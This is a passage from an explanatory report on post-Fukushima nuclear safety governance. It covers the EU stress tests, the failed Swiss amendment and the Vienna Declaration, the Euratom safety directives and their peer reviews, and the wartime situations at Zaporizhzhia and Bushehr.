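Many countries did not fully measure their plants' safety margins against natural hazards. ENSREG reported that only a small number had raised the assumed flood level in steps, as specified. Many others argued that a flood beyond the design level was too unlikely to consider, which is close to what TEPCO had believed. Nearly half of the countries cited only generic margins for earthquakes, without calculating them for their own plants. The reviewers attributed some of this to the short deadline, and accepted that a few sites could not flood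 because of their geography. They asked the remaining regulators to "consider requesting" the missing calculations, which was a mild response given that this part of the test was the closest to what had gone wrong in Japan. But they did publish the gaps, along with failings in countries with a lot of nuclear experience. France, for example, had used probabilistic methods to assess earthquakes at only three of its plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

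The Commission estimated that upgrades would cost €30–200 million per reactor and €10–25 billion for the 132 reactors then operating in the EU. It based this on figures from the French regulator, which oversaw more than a third of those reactors, so the estimate is rough for countries with other designs.

### From action plan to finished work

Each country then wrote a national action plan, with a timetable, by the end of 2012. Sixty-four experts reviewed the plans at a workshop in Brussels in April 2013 (ENSREG, 2013). The Commission wanted countries to finish the vast majority of the work by 2015. In April 2015, experts reviewed the updated plans of 17 countries. The Swiss regulator had to give technical reasons for its delays (ENSI, 2015).

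The process lasted more than a decade in the Czech Republic, one of the countries that had a second visit. Reviewers went to Temelín in autumn 2012, and the first action plan followed in December. ENSREG lists four updates to the plan, in 2014, 2018, 2019 and 2022, before a final report in October 2023. Finland submitted its final report in March 2021, according to ENSREG. Both countries took far longer than the Commission had hoped, but there is a public record of what they promised and when they reported it done.

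Other countries were less diligent. Greenpeace (2021), which assessed eleven plants, found that some countries had published several updates since 2015 and others none. ENSREG issued progress summaries in 2019, 2021 and 2024. According to the European Commission, some countries still had unfinished actions in 2026, and ENSREG planned to monitor those countries until they closed their plans. However, ENSREG planned no further summary reports, so the slowest countries will face less attention than those that finished on time.

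Belarus, Türkiye and Armenia also ran stress tests using the European method, and ENSREG sent a team to Armenia in November 2025 to check on the country's action plan.

### Why the European reviews went further

Both schemes responded to the same accident in the same year, and neither forced a government to take part.

| | IAEA Action Plan | European stress tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | 151 member states | 15 EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine |
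| Scope | 12 areas, from standards to international law | Three topics, assessed for every plant |
| Deadline | No fixed date for hosting a review | October 2011 for operators, December for regulators, April 2012 for reviewers |
| Who chose the plants to visit | The host government | The review team |
| Publicity | Mission reports public unless the host objects | National and peer review reports public |
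| Follow-up | Yearly progress reports until 2015 | Action plans reviewed in 2013 and 2015, with summaries until 2024 |

The contrast is evidence that a voluntary review can be demanding if governments agree on the details beforehand. European operators had a list of questions and a deadline, and their answers went to foreign engineers and, in most countries, to the public. With only 17 governments involved, one that submitted nothing would have stood out, whereas four countries without an OSART mission attracted little notice among the IAEA's 151 member states.

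But the European countries also had advantages that the IAEA can't reproduce. Their heads of government had publicly asked for the stress tests. Their regulators already knew one another through WENRA, and they shared an electricity market and many borders. The Commission paid for meetings and supplied staff. Even so, ENSREG called the review an exceptional exercise that needed too many people to repeat often. Amano's proposal would have required something similar from India, Pakistan and China, whose governments had much less reason to trust the reviewers.

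### What the tests left out

Environmental groups and some governments wanted the tests to cover aircraft crashes. Operators covered these only indirectly, by studying what would happen if a plant lost its power and cooling for any reason. This included some effects of a crash but not a hole in the containment or a large fuel fire. After Oettinger pressed for more, the Commission held a seminar on the subject in September 2012. It found that new designs had to withstand the impact of a large aircraft without a radioactive release, while countries assessed their existing plants in different and sometimes inconsistent ways.

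A separate group of government experts dealt with sabotage and terrorism. It studied countries' methods for protecting plants, not individual sites, and ENSREG's public report left out its conclusions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It is reasonable to keep a plant's weak points from attackers, but as a result the public learned in detail how a reactor would cope with a flood and almost nothing about its defences against an attack.

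The stress tests also left out emergency planning outside the plants. The Commission counted 111 reactors that each had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres, and the Fukushima accident had forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. ENSREG noted strong public demand for a review of evacuation plans, but its mandate did not cover them. The Commission ordered a study instead.

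The objection about ageing also applies to the calculations that the tests did include. Greenpeace (2012) argued that most of Europe's reactors were old and built to designs from decades earlier, and that not all operators had reassessed their sites by modern methods. A margin calculated from drawings assumes that the steel and concrete are still as strong as designed. In its 2012 report, the Commission accepted part of this objection. It cited recent investigations at the Doel 3 reactor in Belgium as a reason to keep checking the condition of plants, and asked regulators to consider ageing in future safety reviews.

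Under the revised EU directive of 2014, European regulators review one another on a chosen topic at least every six years. ENSREG chose ageing for the first round, in 2017–2018. The second, in 2023–2024, covered fire protection.

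## Binding rules: the treaty amendment that failed and the Euratom directives

The stress tests led to upgrades at European plants, but they depended on a political agreement that governments might never repeat. Some European governments wanted a lasting legal duty to prevent another accident like Fukushima, which left land too contaminated to live on. Switzerland proposed such a duty as an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the amendment failed. The EU wrote almost the same objective into a directive, a law that member states must implement through their own legislation.

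### The Swiss proposal

In December 2013, Switzerland submitted an amendment that would have added a paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers design and construction. The Contracting Parties reproduced the text in their report on the conference that considered it. Designers and builders would have had to aim to prevent accidents, mitigate their effects and avoid "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The text also said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

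Most of the trouble came from that second sentence. The designers of a new reactor can plan for a melted core from the start, but the owner of a reactor from the 1970s can only add protection, such as filtered vents or a bunker for backup power, and some of this is very expensive. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* interpreted the amendment as applying the standards for new plants to old ones. But the text set no limit on releases and did not specify which improvements were "appropriate", so a government could also have read it as little more than its existing duty under Article 6 to make reasonably practicable improvements. Another Swiss idea, a ban on building any more "Generation II" reactors, relied on an ambiguous term and was dropped early in the discussions.

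Governments disagreed much less about the amendment's aim. At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties stressed that plants "should" be designed, built and run with the objective of avoiding off-site contamination, and that regulators "should" apply this to existing plants. Switzerland wanted almost the same wording, but with "shall" instead of "should". Two-thirds of the parties present and voting at the meeting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the amendment within a year. According to ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, said that every party accepted the lesson behind the proposal and that the resistance was to changing the treaty.

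The Swiss had a reasonable argument for the amendment. Documents that Bloomberg obtained under a freedom of information law show that at the 2008 review meeting, the last before Fukushima, other countries urged Japan to review the earthquake safety of its reactors, but they could do no more than that. With the amendment, they could at least have asked Japan to show how its old plants met a legal objective. Japanese officials did not believe a severe accident would happen, so they would probably have answered that the plants already met it.

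### Why the United States and Russia objected

The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia and Canada also signalled opposition. In *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, Dahl quoted a senior State Department official who compared it to putting "a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen". The official meant that a treaty built for mutual questioning could not support a demanding technical obligation. He or she also predicted that the dispute would distract governments from real problems. The Americans argued that the amendment would take many years to come into force and that some parties might never ratify it. A European diplomat said the opponents saw the amendment as a matter of national sovereignty.

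Cost was also a factor. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* compared spending on the two largest nuclear fleets after Fukushima. Électricité de France was spending about $13 billion on 59 reactors because the French regulator required a "hardened core" of reinforced bunkers and emergency cooling systems. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for about 100 reactors. That is roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States, although the two totals may not cover the same kinds of work. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists put the difference at up to five times.

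These figures explain why American officials worried about an international rule based on the European approach. American plants were already struggling to compete with cheap natural gas, and if the United States stayed outside the rule, people abroad might conclude that it took safety less seriously. The figures don't show that French plants became safer than American ones, let alone seven times safer, since a portable generator stored in the right place might prevent a meltdown for a small part of the cost of a bunker.

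Russia's reasons are less clear, because its diplomats did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Russia exported more reactors than any other country, so it too had a commercial interest in the rules. At a meeting in October 2014, when relations between Russia and the United States were at their worst since the Cold War, the Russian envoy praised his American counterpart for arguing against the proposal.

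Diplomats told Bloomberg that China and India had given the initiative some support because they were building new reactors, where extra protection costs less. By February, however, the Swiss regulator was listing both among the countries that had not consented.

### The Vienna Declaration

A two-thirds majority could have adopted the amendment at the conference. But the governments preparing for the conference agreed to proceed by consensus, so any opponent could block the amendment. They met at least eight times from July 2014 under Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, who later became the IAEA's Director General. Grossi concluded that the amendment could not win consensus and offered a declaration instead. The conference adopted the declaration unanimously on 9 February 2015.

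ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* explains that Switzerland decided not to insist on a vote it could have won because the amendment would have changed very little. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The countries ready to ratify this one either had no nuclear plants or, like Switzerland, France and most of the EU, already had similar rules in their own law. The United States, China and India would have stayed out, so the amendment would not have covered a large share of the world's reactors.

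This was probably the right decision, though the argument about ratification was partly self-fulfilling. American officials warned that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, and the United States was one of the countries most likely not to ratify it. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reported that some diplomats worried instead that a stricter treaty would put off countries already reluctant to take part fully in peer review.

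The Vienna Declaration contains three principles to guide governments "as appropriate":

1. New plants should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents. If one happens, they should avoid early releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
2. Existing plants should undergo comprehensive safety assessments throughout their lives, to find improvements "oriented to meet the above objective". Operators should make those that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" in a timely manner.
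3. National rules should take into account the IAEA's safety standards and good practices identified at review meetings.

Wanner pointed out that the Declaration was in some ways more specific than the Swiss text, since it mentions early releases and regular assessments. But it is weaker on existing plants. The Swiss text applied the objective to them directly, while the Declaration applies it only to the search for improvements, which can be ruled out because of cost.

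The parties also agreed to apply the principles immediately. Starting with the 2017 review meeting, every national report must give an overview of improvements planned or made at existing plants. That meeting was also to examine the technical criteria each country used. The parties asked the IAEA to consider adding the Declaration's technical elements to its standards.

This gave the Declaration a wider reach than the amendment would have had. Every party with a nuclear power plant submitted a report for the 2026 meeting, including the countries that would not have ratified the amendment. But a report can satisfy the requirement in very general terms. In its report for the 2017 meeting, for example, Euratom cited a European Commission review that had found a "good level of compliance" with EU safety law but also room for improvement. The Commission had based that review on what EU governments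 said about themselves. The parties' conclusions about each country stay confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the Declaration has led anyone to upgrade an old reactor.

### Could Euratom make law on reactor safety?

The EU's nuclear law comes from the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created Euratom, a legally separate body that now has the same members as the EU. The treaty's chapter on health and safety lets the Council, made up of national ministers, set basic standards such as maximum radiation doses. The treaty has no chapter on the safety of nuclear plants, and for decades it was unclear whether Euratom could legislate on plant safety or only on the radiation that reached people.

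The European Commission took the Council to court over how much of the Convention on Nuclear Safety fell within Euratom's powers. An organisation that joins the Convention has to declare which of the treaty's subjects it has powers over. In 1998 the Council's declaration for Euratom listed only two, radiation protection and information for people who might be affected by an emergency. The Commission wanted to add licensing, safety assessment, emergency plans, siting, design and operation.

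The Council and the Commission both accepted that Euratom could not decide whether a plant should open or how it should run. The Council argued that the safety of installations therefore belonged to the member states. The Commission replied that the danger a plant poses to the public is a matter of health protection, regardless of its legal label.

In *Commission v Council* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Communities mostly agreed with the Commission. It refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between protecting public health and the safety of radiation sources, because protecting health requires controlling those sources. The Court held that Euratom could not license a reactor but could legislate for a licensing system that member states had to apply. It ruled that the Council should have included all the disputed subjects, from licensing to operation.

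The ruling was narrower on design and operation, the subjects of Articles 18 and 19. There the judges relied only on the Commission's power to recommend ways of harmonising national rules. They did not decide whether Euratom could also pass binding laws on plant design. The Council passed such laws 12 years later under its power to set basic standards. In the meantime, governments remained protective of their role. In 2007 the Council stated that decisions on safety measures and supervision "remain solely with the operators and national authorities".

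### The directives of 2009 and 2014

*Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2009), the first nuclear safety directive, was adopted in June 2009 and, according to NucNet, made the main international safety principles binding in the EU. It drew on the Convention and the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals, and started from the principle of national responsibility for safety. It mostly required governments to have what the Convention already called for, including licensing, inspection and a separate regulator. Unlike the Convention, it also covered research reactors and fuel-cycle facilities.

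After Fukushima and the stress tests, governments revised it. They adopted Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) on 8 July 2014, five days after the first meeting of Grossi's working group in Vienna. Its new objective is to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid two kinds of release:

- early releases that would require emergency measures outside the plant without enough time to carry them out
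- large releases that would require protective measures that could not be limited in area or time

The objective applies fully to installations that first received a construction licence after 14 August 2014. For those licensed earlier, it is "a reference for the timely implementation of reasonably practicable safety improvements". EU governments had thus agreed to treat existing plants less strictly before the debate in Vienna had properly begun.

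| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration | 2014 directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New plants | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination | Avoid early releases and ones needing long-term protective measures | Avoid early releases and ones needing measures without limits in area or time |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall" apply | Regular assessments; reasonably practicable or achievable improvements | Reassessment at least every 10 years; reasonably practicable improvements |
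| Numerical limit on releases | None | None | None |
| Whom it binds | States that ratified it | No one legally | All EU member states |
| What could follow a breach | Consultation between parties | Questions at a review meeting | A case before the EU's court |

The other changes are more concrete. A regulator must not "seek or take instructions" from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must have its own budget, enough qualified staff and procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and it must be able to publish safety information without another body's clearance. Japan's former regulator, which was part of the economy ministry, would have found these conditions very hard to meet.

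Operators must reassess each installation at least every ten years, checking it against its design basis and looking for improvements that take account of ageing, accidents elsewhere, new research and changes in international standards. Their accident procedures must cover every operating state and accidents at several reactors at once. The stress tests had found that many reactors lacked severe accident guidelines covering all of these states. Governments had until August 2017 to put the directive into effect, and once they did, this gap became illegal.

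The 2009 directive made peer review of regulators compulsory, and the revision kept that duty. Each government must assess its own regulator and legal framework at least every ten years and invite foreign experts to review them. An IRRS mission can serve this purpose, whereas governments outside the EU can choose never to request one. The EU duty covers only "relevant segments" of the framework, so a government may be able to keep an awkward subject out of the review, and it doesn't have to follow the reviewers' advice. The revision added regular reviews that each cover a single technical topic. It also requires a country that has an accident with consequences outside the plant to invite a review without undue delay.

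### How the EU enforces the rules

The Commission checks whether each country has written a directive into national law. It first offers help through meetings and workshops, as Euratom described in a later report under the Convention. If that fails, it can open an infringement procedure, sending a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally taking the country to court.

The European Court of Auditors' *Commission met its nuclear safety responsibilities under Euratom Treaty* (2020) reports that many countries had notified their measures under the 2014 directive on time. Compliance with the sister directive on radioactive waste was worse. The Commission had opened 15 infringement proceedings over it, most of which were still open at the time of the audit. The countries that received formal notices in 2018 included Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to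 ACTMedia's *Nuclear waste* (2018).

The Commission has gone further in enforcing another sister directive, on radiation protection. According to the European Commission's *Ensuring radiation protection*, it sent Latvia a reasoned opinion in December 2021, almost four years after the deadline for adopting the rules, and later referred Latvia to the court. No comparable court case seems to have arisen under the nuclear safety directive.

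That could mean that governments comply with it or that breaches are hard to prove. The Commission can easily show that a country has missed a deadline or left an article out of its law. But to show that a government had failed to require a "reasonably practicable" improvement at a particular reactor, it would have to argue about engineering and cost with a regulator that knows the plant far better. The auditors' favourable verdict doesn't show which explanation is right, because they examined only the Commission's own work and not the technical side of safety.

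The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission update how it checks whether member states have adopted Euratom directives. The Council of the European Union responded formally in *Council conclusions on European Court of Auditors' Special Report 03/2020* (2020). It took note of the advice and, in connection with proposals on nuclear investment, recalled that member states have powers over nuclear safety.

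Under the revised directive, governments had to report to the Commission by July 2020. The European Commission (2022) concluded from those reports that implementation was good overall, with room for improvement, and recommended further reporting in the weaker areas. That was its last general report on the directive. Governments had reduced the reporting duty in 2014 to save work, partly because they already reported under the Convention. As a result, regular general reporting on reactor safety in the EU now takes place under the Convention, which has no sanctions, rather than under the directive, which a court can enforce.

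### Reviews of ageing and fire protection

The directive's most visible product is the topical peer review, a smaller, recurring version of the stress tests. At least every six years, regulators choose one technical subject. Each country assesses itself and publishes the result, and experts from the other countries question it. Countries then write action plans. The governments decided in advance that the reports should not rank plants by safety.

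Nineteen countries took part in the first review, on ageing. Experts, governments and members of the public asked more than 2,300 questions, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*. The reviewers identified four subjects that needed work at European level: ageing programmes as a whole, reactor pressure vessels, concrete containments and concealed pipework, which can corrode unseen where it is buried or set in concrete. Countries promised to inspect such pipes better and to check that electrical cables would still work in a severe accident. They published their action plans in September 2019, but the European Commission reported in 2026 that some had still not finished the work.

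Regulators chose fire protection for the second review because fire is a significant risk at many installations and the stress tests had not covered it. Twenty-two countries took part, and the review produced more than 2,600 questions and comments. ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025) found "no critical deficiencies" in fire protection, but it listed 54 country-specific areas for improvement, along with 38 areas of good performance.

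Some of the technical findings are more worrying than that headline. Safety systems come in duplicate so that one fire can't disable them all, but the cables of every duplicate system meet in the main control room and can't be fully separated there, so plants have to compensate in other ways. Combinations of fire with another hazard account for more than 12% of the fires at nuclear power plants in an OECD database. An earthquake could start several fires at once and, like the flood at Fukushima, defeat several protections together, yet safety analyses generally assume a single fire. Very few countries had systematically screened for combinations of hazards.

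The report also names countries, noting for instance that Denmark does not update the fire hazard analysis for a facility it is dismantling. The summaries of the Convention's review meetings contain nothing so specific.

The method has limits. Countries reported on a selection of their installations and were supposed to apply the lessons to the rest. The reviewers visited only some research reactors and otherwise worked from national reports, as delegates do under the Convention. The stress test teams, by contrast, had inspected power plants.

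The British experience raises some doubt about what the foreign reviewers added. Britain's own assessment had already identified a need for better methods of analysing combined hazards, according to ONR's *Second topical peer review on fire safety published* (2023). The peer review produced no new findings, which the British regulator took as proof that its system worked well, International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire safety at UK nuclear sites praised in European peer review* reported. The regulator may be right, but reviewers who start from a country's own report are also likely to find what it has already found. Even so, preparing for the review made Britain look for weaknesses, and the regulator published an action plan in September 2026, according to Fire Safety Matters' *ONR confirms robust sector fire safety standards* (2026).

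Members of the public could also ask questions. The Joint Project (2025), a network of campaign groups, hired an independent nuclear expert, Oda Becker, to submit questions about the national reports and analyse the answers. Few others submitted any. ENSREG had expected the topic of fire to attract public attention, but interest fell after the first meeting. The third review is due to run from 2027 to 2031, and regulators are still discussing its topic.

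### What the binding form added

The directive had little to do with the most expensive upgrades in Europe. A regulator that wants safer plants and has the power to order upgrades can do so without a European law. France's regulator was already requiring the hardened core by July 2014, when the Council adopted the revised directive, and governments did not have to apply that directive for another three years. Switzerland had similar requirements without being in the EU. Britain, Ukraine, Türkiye and Switzerland all joined the fire review although the directive did not bind them.

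The directive probably matters more where a government would rather do less about nuclear safety. A minister who wants to cut the regulator's budget or give it instructions now risks a legal dispute, and a parliament can't quietly abandon the ten-yearly reassessments. ENSREG had called the stress tests too demanding to repeat often, but under a legal timetable regulators have already completed two smaller reviews, when few voters were thinking about Fukushima. These benefits are hard to measure because they are largely things governments did not do.

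The law added less to the objective itself. Each country still sets its own technical limits and decides which improvements are reasonably practicable, so two regulators could order very different upgrades for the same reactor and both comply. A European limit on releases, or on the chance of one, would be easier to enforce. But calculating that chance requires estimating how often large floods and earthquakes happen, and an operator whose estimate was too optimistic, as TEPCO's was for tsunamis, could meet the limit on paper.

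The Swiss amendment would have had the same gap and would have lacked the EU's means of enforcement. No commission checks whether parties to the Convention have changed their laws, and a government that ignored the new paragraph would have faced only consultation with the other parties. The amendment would mainly have given foreign reviewers a firmer text to quote, and the countries with the most old reactors to upgrade could have avoided even that by not ratifying it.

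## Nuclear plants in war: Zaporizhzhia

The EU directives, the treaties and the review missions work only if one government controls a plant and answers for its safety. That has not been true of Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, since invading Russian forces seized it in early March 2022. They still hold the plant, which is in south-eastern Ukraine, close to the front line. Its six reactors have produced no electricity for more than four years, but their fuel still needs cooling.

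### Power, water and staff

Ten power lines used to connect the plant to the grid. By summer 2025 it relied on one, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). On 4 July 2025, debris from an intercepted drone tripped the protection system at a substation on that line, and the plant ran on diesel generators for almost four hours. The plant had now lost all outside power nine times since the invasion. The fifteenth loss came on 26 April 2026, according to the IAEA's *Update 348*. The twenty-eighth came on 25 November, so about two-thirds of the losses happened in the 17 months after the July 2025 outage.

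The November outage lasted ten days. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that staff saved diesel by shutting down two of the four generators that had started and turning off the site's heating. They also stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time as the coolant warmed. The plant then had enough diesel for more than ten days. On 1 December it told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly the first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). Outside power returned on the evening of 5 December.

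Staff could switch off those pumps only because the fuel had been cooling for years, whereas the reactors that melted down at Fukushima had been running until the earthquake. Ukraine's other three plants, which had nine reactors in service in 2025, depend on the same damaged grid. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned in 2024 that a power loss could be more serious at those plants because their fuel is hotter, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi suggests Zaporizhzhia will not be restarted during conflict*.

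Cooling water became scarcer in June 2023, when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir beside the plant. Workers drilled 11 new wells, which together with two older ones supply up to 300 cubic metres an hour. That is enough for reactors in cold shutdown, the state in which their coolant is well below boiling point, but running the reactors would take far more. In June 2025 Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, said that construction had begun on a floating pumping station that could supply 80,000 cubic metres an hour. The same month, the plant told the IAEA that it hadn't chosen a site for its planned pumping station and expected to build it only after the war.

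Staffing is harder to judge. At a UN Security Council meeting in April 2024, the American delegate said Russia had barred Ukrainian workers who refused Russian citizenship and a Rosatom contract (*Threats to international peace and security*, 2024). He said the remaining operators were too few and improperly trained. In 2025 the IAEA's team counted at least three authorised people for each control room, in line with its earlier reports, and described staffing as fairly stable. But security personnel sometimes stopped employees from talking openly, so the team couldn't fully assess their qualifications. The team also found that maintenance was less thorough than at a plant in normal conditions.

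### Two regulators for one plant

Ukraine's nuclear regulator licensed the plant before the war and still claims authority over it. The plant no longer communicates officially with the regulator or sends it live radiation readings. Russia, which claims to have annexed the region, applies its own law there. It treated the Ukrainian licences as temporarily valid while its regulator, Rostekhnadzor, prepared replacements.

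Rostekhnadzor licensed Unit 1 in December 2025, Unit 2 in February 2026 and Unit 6 in October 2026, each for ten years. It began reviewing Unit 3 in November, and the plant's operators expect that licence in March 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026).

Russia says the plant needs these licences to comply with Russian law, and that it will restart reactors under that law when conditions allow. Rosatom said the Unit 2 licence confirmed that the equipment, safety systems and staff "fully comply" with Russian requirements, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. Ukraine calls the licences legally void, and its Ministry of Energy insists that all six reactors stay in cold shutdown until Russian forces leave and that the plant then return to Ukrainian control.

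The two sides are closer on the immediate question of a restart than this suggests. The operators acknowledge that a licence does not guarantee a restart, and Likhachev has said that the military threat must end first. The IAEA's team also heard that the licences would probably include conditions on outside power and cooling water. The greater danger may lie in an emergency, because a release could cross the front line within hours, and the Ukrainian officials who would have to protect people on the other side have no official channel to the plant through their regulator. Russian organisations were still considering the plant's new emergency plan in August 2025. Plant staff still talk to Ukraine's grid operator about the power lines.

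### What the IAEA improvised

Grossi presented "seven indispensable pillars" to the IAEA's Board on 2 March 2022, a week into the invasion. They are conditions for keeping a plant safe in wartime, and cover:

- the plant's physical integrity
- its safety and security systems
- its staff
- outside power
- supply chains
- radiation monitoring and emergency preparedness
- communications

In May 2023, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi gave the Security Council five principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant. Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it, base heavy weapons there, or put its off-site power supply at risk. Both sides should protect essential equipment from attack and sabotage, and neither should undermine the other principles.

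| Measure | What it rests on | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven pillars | Existing IAEA standards and guidance, which are not binding | All seven compromised by April 2024; six in summer 2025 |
| Five principles | A speech by Grossi, with support from Security Council members and Ukraine | Repeated violations, including a strike on a reactor building |
| Permanent IAEA team, since September 2022 | Ukraine's requests for help and IAEA resolutions; in practice, also Russia's permission | Still there in November 2026, with restricted access |
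| Local ceasefires for repairs | The consent of both sides each time | Nine by December 2026 |

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly called on both sides to implement the pillars and principles fully, but its resolutions on such matters don't bind states. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards inspectors in Ukraine, the safety team has no binding agreement that gives it a right of entry. The IAEA's Board can ask Grossi to monitor the plant, but it can't force Russian soldiers to give the team access. Both the Board and the General Conference have called on Russia to withdraw its personnel, without success.

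### What the observers could see

After drones struck the site on 7 April 2024, the team inspected the top of Unit 6's containment dome and found only superficial damage. In summer 2025 it regularly visited the reactor halls, control rooms, fuel stores, and wells, and watched staff test the diesel generators. Its own radiation measurements that summer were normal.

Armed troops kept the IAEA team out of the western part of every turbine hall. The team had been unable to enter the central spare-parts warehouse since July 2024, and it could not visit a switchyard that serves the 330-kilovolt lines. When military activity reportedly cut one of those lines in February 2026, the team asked again to see the switchyard. The IAEA said its experts had not had access to it for several years. The team saw no heavy weapons in the areas it could visit, but it could not confirm that there were none elsewhere.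 Britain told the Security Council in 2024 that Russia was keeping military vehicles in the turbine halls.

Russia and Ukraine routinely blame each other for attacks, and the IAEA usually reports "military activity" without naming a side. This frustrates anyone who wants to know who is responsible, but it probably helps the agency keep its access and allows both armies to deal with Grossi.

Some of the results are tangible. The last of the six reactors went into cold shutdown in April 2024 after the IAEA recommended it, giving staff more time to respond if cooling were lost. The local ceasefires have let crews repair power lines that neither side could safely have reached alone. It is harder to tell whether the team's presence deters attacks. Power losses became more frequent while the team was there, though they might have been worse without it.

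### The dispute inside the Convention

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety met in March 2023, a year after Russia seized the plant. Every country group discussed the war's effects on nuclear safety, according to the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. But the meeting's summary needed consensus, which gave Russia a veto, and the statement's signatories regretted that the summary did not "accurately reflect" those discussions. Forty states and Euratom signed the statement, fewer than half of the 91 parties at the time. China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which all have reactors, did not sign.

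In 2026 Ukraine and Russia both tried to report on the plant. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected Russia's claim that the plant had passed into Russian jurisdiction. It argued that under Article 4 only Ukraine could report on the plant, and that accepting a report from a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated it would damage the whole review process.

The preamble to the Convention places responsibility on the state with jurisdiction over a plant, and Russia could point out that its staff run this one and its regulator inspects it. Ukraine has the stronger legal case, because the UN General Assembly declared in October 2022 that the annexation had no validity, and the IAEA follows that resolution. Even so, if other countries discuss Russia's report, they lend support to its claim, but if they refuse, they can question only Ukraine, which can't inspect the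 plant.

Canada worked with like-minded countries to raise the war in several country groups, and CNSC staff said afterwards that the situation had complicated the review. This time the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety did include the subject in their summary. They recorded Ukraine's statement that it could only partly meet its obligations, without naming the country, and a footnote refers readers to the meeting president's separate report for the objections. Canada also signed another joint statement, which called for an immediate end to the invasion and occupation.

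Grossi told the delegates that geopolitical disputes belonged in "appropriate fora" and should not undermine the Convention's technical work. He had a good case, because the IAEA's Board and General Conference can pass resolutions over Russia's objection, whereas a dispute over one paragraph could leave the Convention's parties with no summary at all. But the Convention is largely about whether a country has an independent regulator with authority over its plants, so delegates can hardly review Ukraine's compliance without discussing why its regulator can't enter the country's largest plant.

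### Strikes near Bushehr

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, including Natanz and Fordow, but not the country's only operating power reactor, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast. An operating reactor is a more dangerous target than an enrichment site because its core holds far more fission products.

When the two countries attacked Iran again in 2026, the fighting came much closer to Bushehr. In March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor but did not damage the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. Iran reported another hit on the premises on 24 March. In early April it reported a fourth incident, in which a fragment killed a security guard and debris damaged a building, according to The Whistler's *IAEA Urges Restraint After Repeated Strikes Near Iran Nuclear Plant*.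 Radiation did not rise, and the reactor kept running. According to Reuters (2026), the IAEA used satellite images to confirm on 6 April that strikes had landed nearby, one of them 75 metres from the site perimeter.

Fighting resumed in July. Grossi said on 10 July that the IAEA had seen no direct attack on the Bushehr plant, only strikes nearby, according to Today.Az. A week later, Iranian state media denied an Al Jazeera report that American strikes had damaged the plant (Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026)). The denial is somewhat more believable because Iran had publicised the earlier strikes itself, but it is not independent evidence. The IAEA has confirmed damage close to the reactor, but not to the reactor itself.

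The war also disrupted staffing at Bushehr. Rosatom kept some of its specialists away during the strikes, and Likhachev said they would not return without guarantees of their safety. In August the company planned to raise its staff there to 100 by the autumn, according to Press TV's *Russia's Rosatom plans to increase staff at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026).

In April 2026 Iran had still not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. The United States is a party. Iranian membership would not have protected Bushehr, because the Convention sets out a state's duties for its own plants and doesn't cover attacks on another state's. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions does prohibit most attacks on nuclear power stations that could cause severe civilian losses. Russia and Ukraine are bound by it, but Iran, Israel and the United States have never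 ratified it.

The United Arab Emirates belongs to the Convention. Grossi told the agency's Board that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the country's Barakah plant on 17 May 2026, and that the plant then needed backup power from diesel generators (IAEA (2026)).

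## An agency that both promotes nuclear power and sets its safety norms

The IAEA experts at Zaporizhzhia work for an organisation whose mandate includes promoting nuclear technology. It helps governments plan and build nuclear plants. It also writes the safety standards for those plants and reviews how countries apply them. Critics say an agency with both jobs will be tempted to be too lenient with the industry. In the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments accepted much the same argument for national regulators, agreeing to separate them from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

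### The bargain in the Statute

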